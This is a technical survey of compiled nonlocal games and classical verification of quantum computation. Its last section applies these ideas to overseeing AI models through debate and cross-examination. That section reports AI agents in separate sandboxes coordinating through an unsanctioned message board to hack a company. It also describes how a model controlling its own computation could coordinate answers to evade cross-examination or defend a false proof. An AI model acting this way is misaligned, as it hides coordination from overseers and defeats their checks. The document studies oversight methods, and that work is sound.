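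Every XOR game has a proof of this form. The expression to be bounded never multiplies two of Alice's answers together, so one can complete the square for each of her answers separately, which leaves a sum of squares in Bob's answers alone. In 2024, Cui and colleagues proved that an efficient quantum prover can exceed the quantum value of any compiled two-player XOR game by at most a negligible amount. Also that year, Baroni and colleagues obtained bounds for XOR games and for versions of CHSH in which each player chooses among d answers instead of two.

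In the compiled triangle test, an efficient quantum prover therefore passes a round with probability at most 0.933 plus a negligible amount. To reduce the chance of passing every round to one in a hundred, the verifier needs 67 rounds, played one after another with fresh keys. About 25 rounds would be enough against a classical prover.

### The commuting-operator value

Other games may need more complicated squares, and for some games, no finite sum of squares proves the exact bound. Kulpe and colleagues' argument covers every two-player game, but their bound uses a slightly different measure of what separated players can do.

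Physicists have two models of separated players. In the tensor-product model, the shared system has two parts and each player measures only one of them. In the commuting-operator model, both players measure a single shared system, and each of Alice's measurements must commute with each of Bob's, so the joint distribution of their answers does not depend on who measures first. A game's commuting-operator value is the highest winning probability that players can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, in this model.

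Measurements on separate parts always commute, so the commuting-operator value is at least the quantum value. Commuting measurements cannot be used to send signals, so the commuting-operator value is at most the no-signalling value. The quantum and commuting-operator models allow the same strategies when the shared system has finite dimension, as any fixed number of qubits does, but can differ when its dimension is infinite. For XOR games, a theorem of Tsirelson implies that the quantum and commuting-operator values are equal, so the earlier bounds fit the general pattern.

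Kulpe and colleagues proved that, for any efficient quantum strategy and any fixed margin, such as 0.001, the strategy's winning probability stays below the commuting-operator value plus that margin once the security parameter is large enough.

### From a sequence of provers to separated players

The proof starts from an idealized game without encryption. In this game, the prover's state after its first answer, averaged over the possible answers, is exactly the same for every first question x.

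The usual CHSH strategy has this property. After x = 0, Bob's qubit points at angle 0 or π/2 with equal probability, depending on Alice's answer. After x = 1, it points at π/4 or 3π/4, again with equal probability. Without Alice's answer, no measurement can distinguish these two mixtures. Alice's qubit is entangled with Bob's, so she can produce either mixture from a distance by choosing her measurement angle.

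This works in general for finite-dimensional systems. If the averaged state is the same for every x, a separated Alice whose system is suitably entangled with Bob's can choose a measurement for each x that gives the prover's first answer and leaves Bob's system in the matching state. Bob then makes the prover's second measurement, so the separated players do exactly as well as the idealized prover.

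In the compiled game, the averaged states for different x only have to be indistinguishable by efficient tests. Kulpe and colleagues show that this condition covers not just Bob's actual answers but the average of every fixed polynomial in his measurements, because one can combine the circuits for these measurements into a larger circuit that is still efficient. One such polynomial is B₀B₁ + B₁B₀ from the CHSH proof.

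These differences disappear as the keys get longer. To take the limit, the proof describes the prover by a list of averages, one for every polynomial in Bob's measurements and every question and answer of Alice's. This list has the same format for all key lengths, whereas the prover's states can differ in size because a prover facing longer keys may use more qubits. Each entry stays within fixed bounds, so there is a sequence of increasing key lengths along which all the entries converge.

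In the limit, the averages that leave out Alice's answer no longer depend on her question. A standard construction from operator algebra then rebuilds a quantum system and Bob's measurements from the list, and another theorem gives measurements for Alice that commute with Bob's. The rebuilt system may have infinite dimension, so the bound from this proof is the commuting-operator value rather than the ordinary quantum value.

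### A limit is not a rate

A verifier has to choose one key length, and the theorem's limit does not bound the prover's winning probability at any particular length. For example, suppose a prover could exceed the commuting-operator value by 1/log₂ λ, where λ is the security parameter. This excess tends to zero, so it is consistent with the theorem, but it is still 0.1 at λ = 1,024 and 0.05 when λ is about a million. In a game with a value of 0.85, the prover would win 95 per cent of the time at λ = 1,024.

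In *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games*, Klep, Paddock and colleagues (2025) set out to show that the excess shrinks quickly. The existing theorem allowed for an excess that falls only as one over a polynomial in λ, or even more slowly. The results for XOR games rule this out by showing that the excess is negligible.

### Bounds from semidefinite programmes

A linear programme gives a game's no-signalling value. Computing the commuting-operator value takes semidefinite programmes, which can also constrain a matrix of unknowns to be positive semidefinite. If the matrix entries are averages of products of measurements, this constraint means that no square can have a negative average.

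Navascués, Pironio and Acín introduced the standard hierarchy of such programmes in 2008. Higher levels include longer products of Alice's and Bob's measurements. Each level gives an upper bound on the commuting-operator value, and the bounds fall towards that value as the level rises.

This hierarchy includes unknowns such as the average of A₀A₁, which has no meaning in a compiled game. Klep and colleagues use a sequential version that contains only products of Bob's measurements. It has a separate matrix for each question and answer of Alice's. For CHSH, one matrix might contain the average of B₀B₁ over the runs in which Alice received 0 and answered 1. The programme requires that

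- every matrix be positive semidefinite, along with some related matrices that keep Bob's probabilities between 0 and 1, and
- the matrices for each of Alice's questions, added up over her answers, give the same total.

The second requirement expresses that Bob learns nothing about Alice's question. The sequential hierarchy also converges to the commuting-operator value.

For each fixed level n, Klep and colleagues prove that an efficient quantum prover wins with probability at most

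commuting-operator value + ε(n) + a negligible term,

where ε(n) is the amount by which level n overestimates the commuting-operator value. A compiled prover's matrices satisfy the first requirement, but the totals for different questions may differ slightly. Level n contains only finitely many products, so the largest of these differences is negligible. Klep and colleagues split the matrices into a part that meets both requirements exactly and two small corrections. The exact part cannot score more than the value of level n, and the corrections change the score by a negligible amount.

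For example, suppose a game's commuting-operator value is 0.80 and level 3 gives 0.82. Then no efficient quantum prover can win with probability more than negligibly above 0.82. The verifier can use this bound without knowing the commuting-operator value. If a higher level gives exactly 0.80, no such prover can win with probability more than negligibly above 0.80. For CHSH and every other two-player XOR game, level 2 gives the exact commuting-operator value.

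A level may also have what Klep and colleagues call a flat optimal solution, in which including longer products does not increase the rank of the matrices (the number of independent rows). Such a solution gives an optimal strategy for separated players that uses a finite-dimensional system, so the quantum and commuting-operator values are equal. If the honest prover can run this strategy efficiently, the maximum value that efficient provers can achieve in the compiled game differs from the game's quantum value by at most a negligible amount. CHSH has a flat optimal solution at level 3.

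These results do not give the size of the error for a particular key length, such as 2,000 bits. The negligible term depends on the encryption scheme, the level and the prover's strategy. Calculating it would require an explicit bound on how well an attacker with given resources can distinguish ciphertexts, and then following that bound through the proof. The level n must also stay fixed as the keys grow. Raising n along with λ would shrink ε(n), but the proof does not control how the negligible term changes with n.

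Each semidefinite programme has a dual, whose solutions are proofs of the upper bound. In these hierarchies, the proofs are sums of squares like the one for CHSH. Natarajan and Zhang asked in 2023 whether a hierarchy of such proofs could capture the value of a compiled game. *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games* (2025) takes this approach.

### Games with more players

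In a compiled game with three players, the prover answers two encrypted questions before it receives the last one in the clear. The second player's operation therefore produces an encrypted answer and also changes the state that the last player will measure. The proof must track this change as well as the probabilities of the second player's answers.

Klep and colleagues report that concurrent work extended the asymptotic bound to any number of players. *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (2025) then gave quantitative bounds by introducing a hierarchy for quantum instruments, operations that give a result and leave behind a changed state. As with two players, if some level of the hierarchy reaches the commuting-operator value, the prover's excess over that value is negligible, and a flat optimal solution gives the same guarantee for the ordinary quantum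 value.

### Why no general rate can exist for the quantum value

In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that MIP* = RE, where MIP* stands for multi-prover proofs whose provers share entanglement. They showed how to convert any computer program into a two-player game whose quantum value is 1 if the program halts and at most 1/2 if it runs forever. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, no algorithm can estimate the quantum value of every game, even roughly.

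No formula can give, for every game, a level of the hierarchy that comes within 0.1 of the quantum value. If one existed, we could convert any program into a game, solve that level and check whether the result was near 1 or at most 0.6. This would decide whether the program halts, which is impossible to do for every program.

For some games, no level of the hierarchy comes close to the quantum value. Suppose that for every program that never halts, some level for its game were below 1. Then we could again solve the halting problem by running a program while solving the levels for its game one after another, since either the program would halt or a level would drop below 1. So some program that never halts must give a game for which every level stays at 1. This game has a commuting-operator value of 1 but a quantum value of at most 1/2.

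For such a game, the general theorems do not rule out a prover that wins the compiled version every time, but they also do not show that an efficient prover could do so. Natarajan and Zhang expected the commuting-operator value to have no real role in compiled games, because a finite key length should restrict the prover to a finite-dimensional system, but they did not know how to prove this.

MIP* = RE does not by itself rule out a general rate of convergence to the commuting-operator value. But Klep and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, for some games, the standard hierarchy does not reach this value at any finite level, and they show that the sequential hierarchy does not either. For these games ε(n) is positive at every level, and it remains open whether the prover's true excess is negligible. Klep and colleagues also note that no algorithm can decide, for every game a verifier might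 choose, whether the game has a finite-dimensional quantum realization.

### Why asking in turn does better than asking all at once

The table shows how often an efficient prover can win CHSH under each arrangement, up to a small error.

| Arrangement | Classical | Quantum |
|---|---|---|
| Separated players | 0.75 | 0.854 |
| One-round compiler with spooky encryption | 1 | 1 |
| Sequential compiler | 0.75 | 0.854 |

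With the one-round compiler, a verifier who relies on semantic security alone must allow for every no-signalling strategy. The sequential compiler gives a stronger guarantee because the prover makes its second measurement in the clear. After its first answer, the prover must hold a state that lets it answer either question, y = 0 or y = 1, and an attacker can measure B₀B₁ + B₁B₀ on that state without a key. In the one-round protocol, both answers are encrypted, so the attacker cannot run this test.

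The sequential compiler does not remove the advantage that entanglement gives to separated players. Some multi-prover proofs are sound against classical provers but not against entangled ones, and a quantum prover can also cheat in their compiled versions. Soundness against a quantum prover therefore requires an original game in which false claims have a low quantum value and, if the soundness proof relies on the general theorems, a low commuting-operator value.

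## Checking quantum computations with compiled games

Compiled CHSH gives a customer evidence that a rented machine is quantum, but not that it ran the customer's program correctly. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Nobody knows how to give a short classical proof of every answer to these problems. QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, is the class of problems for which a quantum computer can check a proposed proof in polynomial time, and the proof may be a quantum state.

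Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani showed in 2013 that a classical verifier can check any BQP computation by questioning two entangled provers who cannot communicate. In 2018 Mahadev used a very different method to do the same with a single prover, under cryptographic assumptions. Natarajan and Zhang connected the two results in 2023 by compiling a two-player game into a single-prover protocol for BQP.

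### What a near-perfect CHSH score reveals

Their protocol relies on a property of CHSH called rigidity: a prover that wins almost as often as possible must make its two unencrypted measurements in essentially one way. The proof uses the same squares that gave the bound of cos²(π/8). A prover can reach the bound only if the average of each square is 0, apart from negligible terms. After an encrypted 0, measuring (B₀ + B₁)/√2 must then always give the decrypted first answer, which is +1 or −1, so the square of this quantity must always be 1. Multiplying out gives

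(B₀ + B₁)²/2 = 1 + (B₀B₁ + B₁B₀)/2,

so B₀B₁ + B₁B₀ must be 0 on the prover's state. Measurements with this property are said to anticommute.

The standard example is measuring a qubit at angle 0, called a Z measurement, and at angle π/4, called an X measurement. When the result of one is certain, the two possible results of the other are equally likely. Whatever hardware the prover uses, some part of it must therefore behave like a qubit on which the prover makes Z and X measurements.

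If the prover wins with probability cos²(π/8) − ε, the average square of B₀B₁ + B₁B₀ is at most 96√2·ε plus a negligible term. For ε = 0.0001 this bound is about 0.014. For ε above 0.03 it gives no information, because it exceeds 4, the largest value the average can take. The theorem restricts only the measurements that the prover makes in the clear, not what it does under encryption.

### Turning a computation into checks on pairs of qubits

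The verifier now needs a way to check a computation using only Z and X measurements. A standard conversion turns a quantum program and its input into a Hamiltonian, which is a weighted list of checks on n qubits. Each check consists of measuring two of the qubits, either both in Z or both in X, and multiplying the results, which are each +1 or −1. The weighted average of these products is the energy of the qubits' state.

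If the program accepts, some state has energy at most α. The prover can prepare such a state, called a history state, by putting all the steps of the computation into one superposition. If the program rejects, every state has energy at least β, which exceeds α by one over some polynomial in n.

A verifier with a small quantum device could ask for the history state, pick a check at random and measure two qubits. A classical verifier has to let the prover measure them, and a dishonest prover could invent the results.

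### Three tests with the same unencrypted questions

In the game that Natarajan and Zhang compile, Alice and Bob share n entangled pairs of qubits. Bob is asked, with equal probability, to measure all his qubits in the Z basis or all of them in the X basis, and he returns n bits. Alice's question specifies which of three tests she must carry out. In the compiled game, a single prover answers Alice's question under encryption and then Bob's without encryption.

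Bob's n bits give the verifier the results of many measurements at once. For a string a of n bits, let Z(a) be the XOR of Bob's Z results at the positions where a has a 1, and define X(b) the same way for his X results. On real qubits, Z(a) and X(b) anticommute if the number of positions where a and b both have a 1 is odd, and otherwise they commute. The verifier picks a at random and takes b from one of the X checks on the list, so b has exactly two 1s. With four qubits and b = 0110, for example, X(b) anticommutes with Z(1010), which shares one position with it, and commutes with Z(0111), which shares two.

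- **CHSH test.** If the number of common 1s is odd, Alice plays CHSH, with Z(a) and X(b) as Bob's two possible answers.
- **Commutation test.** If the number is even, Alice measures both Z(a) and X(b) on her own qubits and returns two bits. The verifier compares one of them with Bob's result. A prover that always passes has fixed both of Bob's possible results in advance, so the two measurements must commute on its state.
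- **Teleportation test.** Alice transfers the history state to Bob's qubits by measuring each of its qubits jointly with her half of an entangled pair. Each of Bob's qubits then takes on the state of the transferred qubit, apart from a possible swap or sign change like those in Mahadev's encryption. Alice's results show which changes occurred. The verifier decrypts them, corrects Bob's bits and evaluates one randomly chosen check.

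The encryption hides which of the three tests is being run, and Bob's two questions are equally likely in each. By semantic security, the prover's unencrypted measurements must therefore behave almost like Z and X in the teleportation test too.

The prover can teleport the wrong state or misreport Alice's results. But false corrections only change which n-qubit state the verifier's results describe. If the program rejects, every such state has energy at least β.

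### The cost of a small gap

A dishonest prover could do slightly worse in the first two tests to do better in the third, the teleportation test. If it falls short by ε in the first two, the error in its certified measurements can grow in proportion to √ε, and this error must stay well below β − α. Natarajan and Zhang therefore have the verifier choose the teleportation test with a probability κ proportional to (β − α)², so the prover has little to gain by doing this.

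As a result, the best acceptance probabilities for true and false claims differ by only κ(β − α)/8. If β − α were 0.01 and κ were 0.0001, the difference would be about one in eight million. The number of rounds needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse of its square, so the verifier would need tens of trillions.

The protocol does have an advantage over Mahadev's in its assumptions. Her proof requires claw-free functions with the adaptive hard-core bit property, which cryptographers know how to obtain only from learning with errors (LWE). Natarajan and Zhang's protocol can use any quantum homomorphic encryption scheme, or even an interactive protocol that lets a client delegate Alice's part without revealing her question.

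### Short messages for QMA

A verifier who wants to save work needs both a larger gap and shorter messages. Metger, Natarajan and Zhang achieved both in *Succinct arguments for QMA from standard assumptions via compiled nonlocal games* (2024). Bartusek and colleagues had built a succinct argument for QMA in 2022 from Mahadev's protocol, in which the verifier sends a separate key for every qubit of the proof. To compress the keys, they needed indistinguishability obfuscation that withstands quantum attacks, which nobody has built from standard assumptions. A compiled game needs only one key, however many qubits the proof has.

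Metger and colleagues run many copies of the QMA check in parallel, which raises the gap β − α to almost 1. Each check on the resulting list may involve many qubits, some measured with Z and others with X. The list is exponentially long, so naming one of its checks could take about as many bits as there are qubits. They therefore use a pseudorandom generator to select a smaller collection of checks and send Bob a seed of polylogarithmic length.

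The CHSH and commutation tests do not cover these mixed instructions, so the game needs another test. For example, Alice measures all her qubits with X while Bob follows either the same instruction or a mixed one. The verifier checks that their results agree wherever both used X.

For separated players, such a test is routine to analyze because one can replace a measurement on Alice's particles with a matching one on Bob's. This doesn't work for a single prover, which has no separate particles. Metger and colleagues instead proved a new version of a theorem by Gowers and Hatami, which shows that operators that approximately follow a group's multiplication table are close to operators that follow it exactly. The original version averages uniformly over pairs of group elements, while the new one allows any distribution for one element of the pair, including the one that the mixed instructions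 produce.

Alice's questions are also too long, since a and b have n bits each. The verifier therefore draws both from a small-bias set, following an idea of de la Salle. This is a list of polynomially many strings in which the XOR of the bits at any fixed choice of positions is 0 for about half of the strings, as it is among all 2ⁿ strings. Specifying a string on the list takes only about log n bits.

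Testing only pairs from the list also limits the average violation of the commutation rules over all 4ⁿ pairs (a, b), even though almost all of them are never tested directly. All of Bob's Z(a) come from a single measurement, so even for a dishonest prover Z(a) times Z(a′) is exactly Z(a XOR a′), and the same holds for X. A few strings can therefore represent all the others. With a bias of 0.1, the average violation over all pairs is at most 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 times the average over pairs from the list, plus a negligible term.

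Bob's answers are still n bits long. Shortening them within the two-player game would require the most technical part of the proof that MIP* = RE, and Metger and colleagues saw no clear way to analyse it after compilation. So they compile the game first and then shorten the answers with a method of Bartusek and colleagues based on Kilian's protocol. The prover sends hashes of its long answers and gives a succinct argument that it knows acceptable answers with those hashes.

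The final protocol has a constant number of rounds and a constant gap between the acceptance probabilities for true and false statements. Its total communication is polylogarithmic in the length of the statement and polynomial in the security parameter λ. The verifier's running time is nearly linear in the length of the statement, plus a polynomial in λ and log T, where T is the size of the quantum circuit that checks the proof. The honest prover needs polynomially many copies of the quantum proof. The protocol uses quantum homomorphic encryption and collapsing hash functions, the quantum counterpart of collision-resistant ones, and LWE is enough for both. Gunn, Kalai, Natarajan and Villányi built succinct arguments for QMA from LWE at the same time by another method.

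### Any protocol between entangled provers

Each of these protocols required a separate analysis of one game. *Compiling Any MIP\* into a (Succinct) Classical Interactive Argument* (Huang and Kalai, 2025) gave a general construction for protocols in which a classical verifier questions entangled provers. The construction does not use the sequential compiler.

The construction begins with an imaginary prover that receives all the questions unencrypted but runs the honest provers' programs, one on each question. It can cheat only by choosing a different starting quantum state for the programs. This prover can do no better than separated provers, because each program uses only its own question and its own part of the state.

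The conversation, including the verifier's coin tosses and final decision, then becomes one fixed quantum circuit with the starting state as its unknown input. If the original statement is true, some starting state makes the circuit accept with high probability, and if it is false, no state does. This makes the original statement a QMA-type statement about the circuit, although the circuit may be larger than polynomial size if the honest provers run for longer than polynomial time.

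The real prover must now show that a suitable state exists. It converts the state into a form that can be checked by measuring each qubit with Z or X. It then commits to the result using the scheme of Gunn and colleagues, which needs only one short key for all the qubits. The verifier sends a short seed that determines the measurement for each qubit, and the prover opens its commitment to match. A final step compresses the prover's messages with hashes, as in the protocol of Metger and colleagues.

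Let T ≤ 2^λ be a bound on the honest provers' running time. Huang and Kalai prove that if LWE is hard for poly(T)-time quantum attackers, the argument is sound against poly(T)-time quantum provers. The number of rounds and the communication are polynomial in λ. The verifier's time is also polynomial in λ, plus a term nearly linear in the length of the statement. The honest prover runs in time polynomial in that of the original provers, but it needs many copies of their starting state, whose amplitudes must be real. If the amplitudes are not real, the argument remains sound, but the honest prover may not be efficient.

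This result is compatible with the weaker general bounds for the sequential compiler, which use the commuting-operator value because they must cover every strategy in the compiled game. Huang and Kalai's verifier checks only whether some state makes the known honest programs succeed, so their result does not involve that value. Their theorem applies to protocols that decide whether a statement is true, and they leave preserving the value of an arbitrary game to future work. In a later note, they credit a concurrent paper with resolving the quantum soundness of the sequential compiler.

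The construction does not extend to everything that entangled provers can prove. They can prove that a program halts, but no computable function of the program's length bounds the honest provers' running time. If one did, the construction's first step would turn the halting problem into one that a computer could solve by brute force.

### Succinct arguments without learning with errors

All of these succinct arguments can be based on LWE, but none is known from assumptions as simple as collision-resistant hashing, which was all Kilian needed for NP. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) narrows this gap. Its construction needs collapsing hash functions and oblivious state preparation, a protocol in which a classical client makes a server prepare a qubit with a definite Z result or a definite X result, without the server learning which. Any trapdoor claw-free function that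 withstands quantum attacks is enough for this, so the assumption could be the hardness of LWE, of a problem about group actions, or of deciding whether two lattices have the same shape.

The first half of the construction is a compiled game. An interactive protocol replaces homomorphic encryption and has the prover run Alice's circuit without revealing her question. Deeper circuits take more rounds. Earlier compiled games under such assumptions also had a small gap, so the number of repetitions grew with the size of the quantum proof. The new protocol uses a simplified form of Metger and colleagues' game, which has a constant gap and a shallow circuit for Alice. The number of rounds is then polynomial in λ alone, although the messages are still long.

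The second half compresses the messages. The prover's answers can again be replaced by hashes, but the verifier's messages are harder to shorten. Each is a long string f(x) computed from a short secret seed x, and sending the seed itself would give away the verifier's secrets. With classical messages alone, it is impossible to deliver f(x) in few bits while hiding everything else about x, under the usual simulation-based definition of hiding. A method introduced by Zhang uses a quantum state instead:

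1. The verifier picks two seeds x₀ and x₁ with random labels r₀ and r₁, and sends a superposition of (0, x₀, r₀) and (1, x₁, r₁).
2. The prover computes f on the seed in both branches. It then erases the seed with a measurement that does not show which branch it came from.
3. The prover measures the first bit b and the label, and returns both. It now holds f(x_b) but not x_b, while the verifier knows x_b.

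In some randomly chosen runs, the verifier instead asks for other measurements to test whether the prover followed the first two steps. The new work extends the method to messages that also depend on the prover's earlier answers. It also uses oblivious state preparation so that a classical verifier can have the prover itself create the superposition.

The final protocol needs a number of bits polynomial in λ, and the verifier's time is the statement's length multiplied by a polynomial in λ. The LWE-based protocols add such a polynomial to the length instead, so long statements are faster to verify with them. The compression also raises a cheating prover's chance of success by up to ε, which the verifier can set to one over any polynomial, with overhead polynomial in 1/ε. Under the LWE assumption, the same approach gives the first succinct arguments for sampling problems, whose output is a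 random sample instead of a yes or no.

### Cost nearly proportional to the circuit

Succinct arguments reduce the verifier's work, but a customer of a scarce quantum computer also has to pay for the prover's work. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026) compares the total work several protocols require for a circuit with g gates. Mahadev's protocol needs about g³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million gates, excluding any factor for security. The two-prover protocol of 2013 needs at least g⁸¹⁹² operations.

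The cubic overhead comes from checking the energy of a history state, because the known conversions give a gap that shrinks as the circuit grows. Holler and Natarajan therefore start from a protocol by Broadbent that checks the circuit directly. Her verifier can send single qubits, each in one of ten states. The verifier hides the data with random swaps and sign changes, and tracks how each gate alters them as the prover runs the circuit on these qubits. Each T gate needs an extra prepared qubit. Some runs are tests whose correct results the verifier knows, and the prover cannot distinguish them from real computations.

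With a compiled game, a classical verifier does not need to send qubits. The prover measures Alice's halves of many entangled pairs under encryption, which leaves Bob's halves in random states from Broadbent's set. The verifier can learn these states by decrypting Alice's results, but the prover cannot. CHSH-like tests of Z and X alone cannot certify all ten states, so the game also tests three further measurements. The game cannot distinguish the states from their complex conjugates, because conjugating all the states and measurements leaves the probabilities unchanged. Holler and Natarajan show that the prover holds a classical mixture of the two versions, not a superposition of them.

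The error in this preparation must not grow with the number of qubits. An earlier method by Gheorghiu and Vidick uses resources that scale as about 1/ε³ to prepare one qubit with error ε. To keep the total error constant over g qubits, each qubit would need an error of about 1/g, so the total resources would scale as about g⁴, which is worse than Mahadev's protocol. In the new game, the error does not depend on the number of qubits.

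The resulting protocol for BQP has a total complexity of g times a polynomial in λ and log g. If LWE is secure against sub-exponential quantum attacks, λ can be polylogarithmic in g and the total is nearly linear. With ordinary polynomial hardness, the total is at most about g^(1+δ) for any δ > 0. The number of rounds grows with the number of layers of T gates. Zhang achieved linear complexity in 2022, but for a different model of quantum computing and with a quantum random oracle. Converting an ordinary circuit to that model can increase its size by a polynomial factor.

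The table compares the five protocols, where |x| is the length of the statement, λ is the security parameter and g is the number of gates.

| Protocol | Problems covered | Rounds | Verifier's work | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and Zhang | BQP | Two per repetition, with polynomially many repetitions | Polynomial in the size of the computation | Quantum homomorphic encryption |
| Metger and colleagues | QMA | Constant | Nearly linear in \|x\|, plus a polynomial in λ and log T for a checking circuit of size T | Quantum homomorphic encryption and collapsing hash functions (LWE is enough) |
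| Huang and Kalai | Problems with an MIP* protocol whose honest provers run in time at most T | Polynomial in λ | Nearly linear in \|x\|, plus a polynomial in λ | LWE is hard for quantum attackers with time polynomial in T |
| *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* | QMA | Polynomial in λ | \|x\| times a polynomial in λ | Oblivious state preparation and collapsing hash functions |
| Holler and Natarajan | BQP | Proportional to the layers of T gates | At most the total cost, which is nearly linear in g | LWE with sub-exponential hardness |

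## Encrypted questions to one AI model in place of isolated copies

In some proposals for overseeing AI models, an overseer questions several copies of one model, much as the verifier in a multi-prover proof questions several provers. These proposals grew out of debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested for questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

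*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) added cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. In the version described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), one debater, Bob, can question a copy of the other, Alice, from two moves earlier. That copy has not seen the later moves, so it cannot adapt its answer to them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines cross-examination as questioning independent copies that do not communicate. It suggests running several copies of a language model or, with fewer resources, querying one model after deleting the earlier messages from its context. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still analyses a protocol of this kind.

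Separation can fail in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents running in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

Nobody appears to have proposed replacing the copies with encrypted questions to a single model. The closest work, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), does not encrypt questions, although Kalai helped develop the encrypted-query method. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They instead use a single prover that may consult an outside source, such as human experts, many times during a computation. In one of their protocols, the prover commits to all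 its questions and the answers with a Merkle tree and gives a short argument that its result follows from them. The verifier then opens a few random entries and checks them against the source.

This works if the result would stay the same even with a small fraction of the experts' answers wrong. If that fraction is 5 per cent, a false result requires more than 5 per cent wrong answers, and 90 random checks would have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing them all. As in Kilian's protocol, the commitment fixes the answers before the prover learns which ones the verifier will check, so the verifier doesn't need to hide the questions. The case for encrypted cross-examination therefore rests on inference from the general theorems and on measurements of the resources needed to run encrypted models.

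### Running a language model on encrypted text

A model cannot answer a ciphertext pasted into its prompt, because the ciphertext looks like random numbers. The server has to evaluate the whole network homomorphically, meaning on encrypted data without decrypting it. Recent systems mostly use CKKS, a scheme that encrypts lists of real numbers and allows approximate addition and multiplication. The verifier splits its question into tokens (words or parts of words), converts each token into a list of numbers and encrypts the lists. The server multiplies the encrypted lists by the model's weights, which it holds unencrypted, and replaces the network's remaining functions with polynomials. It also regularly runs bootstrapping, a slow procedure that refreshes a ciphertext so that it can be multiplied more times.

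Several groups have timed this on Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measure how long the model takes to process a prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) adds up the measured times of the network's parts to calculate the time to generate each token of the answer. The table also includes BERT-Base, an older model with about 110 million parameters.

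| Source | Model and task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, processing a prompt | Several GPUs | 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, processing 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, processing 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, processing 128 encrypted tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
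| Yu, Soto and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, generating one token | One A100 | 97 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base, complete run | One H100 | 15 s |

We can estimate the time for unencrypted inference from the GPU's memory speed, because with short inputs a GPU spends most of its time reading the weights from memory. Llama-3-8B has 16 gigabytes of weights at two bytes per parameter. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so it needs at least 8 milliseconds per token, and an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to process a short prompt. Real programs are a little slower than this, but encryption still slows the model by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

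An answer of 300 tokens would take about eight hours on an A100 instead of two or three seconds. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) switches to a second encryption scheme for some of the functions that CKKS handles badly, and reports speedups of 1.5 to 2.1 times over *Cachemir*. If that holds for this model and answer length, the answer would take about four to five and a half hours.

Using the polynomials seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all, on ordinary text. In a test by Yu, Soto and colleagues, the approximated model recognized paraphrases 71.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the original. But each polynomial is accurate only over a limited range of inputs. Fan and colleagues set these ranges from sample texts and widen them by a factor of 1.2, but note that this does not guarantee that every input will fall inside. An unusual question could therefore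 make an honest model answer wrongly, and a cross-examiner may well ask unusual questions.

Larger models would need more computing resources, probably at least in proportion to their size. Encrypted inference with Llama-3-8B already needs 112 terabytes of memory before Jayashankar and colleagues compress the model's weights about a hundredfold. Many large models also save work by running only some parts of the network for each token. A server that cannot read the token cannot tell which parts to run, so it would probably have to run them all, just as a PIR server has to process its whole database. The model also could not search the web or use other tools while producing an encrypted answer, unless those tools worked on ciphertexts too.

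### Who controls the computation

If the operator runs the encrypted evaluation and the model's weights are fixed, the operator's program applies the same network to each ciphertext separately. The strategy is therefore local, meaning that each answer depends only on its own question, the unencrypted text that both runs share and any random numbers the operator supplies. The weights may contain a plan for telling a consistent false story, but isolated copies have the same weights and could follow the same plan. A spooky strategy, which coordinates answers across ciphertexts, needs a program that combines the two ciphertexts. The network cannot supply one, because it computes on the numbers inside the ciphertexts and never receives the ciphertexts.

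In this arrangement, however, encryption adds little. A verifier who trusts the operator to evaluate each ciphertext separately could also trust it to run the model twice on unencrypted questions, with an empty context each time, which would take about one ten-thousandth of the computation. Encryption would still hide the questions from the operator. It might also prevent some accidental leaks between runs, since a shared log or cache would contain only ciphertexts.

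If the operator is dishonest, it becomes the prover and can combine the ciphertexts itself. The designers of these systems do not try to prevent this. They assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn the client's data. Jayashankar and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption does not by itself guarantee that the server computed correctly. The theorems about encrypted queries instead assume that the prover may run any efficient program.

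A model has the same freedom if it controls the computation, for example as an agent that receives the ciphertexts as files and can write and run programs. It could then use a spooky strategy if the encryption scheme permits one. The attack by Dodis and colleagues works on a particular LWE scheme for single bits and may not work on CKKS, but semantic security alone does not rule out a similar attack. To answer honestly under encryption, the agent would also need a great deal of computing time and either a copy of its own weights or another program that can answer for it. An overseer who distrusts the model may not want to give it any of these.

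### A symbol that changes its meaning

The theorems could help against a model with this much control, as in this invented example. Suppose a model defends a false six-step proof that uses the symbol d in every step. Step 1 is correct only if d is a distance, and step 6 only if d is the square of that distance. Steps 2 to 5 do not show where the meaning changes.

The verifier asks each of two copies whether d means "distance" or "square" in one particular step. It chooses at random from nine pairs of steps:

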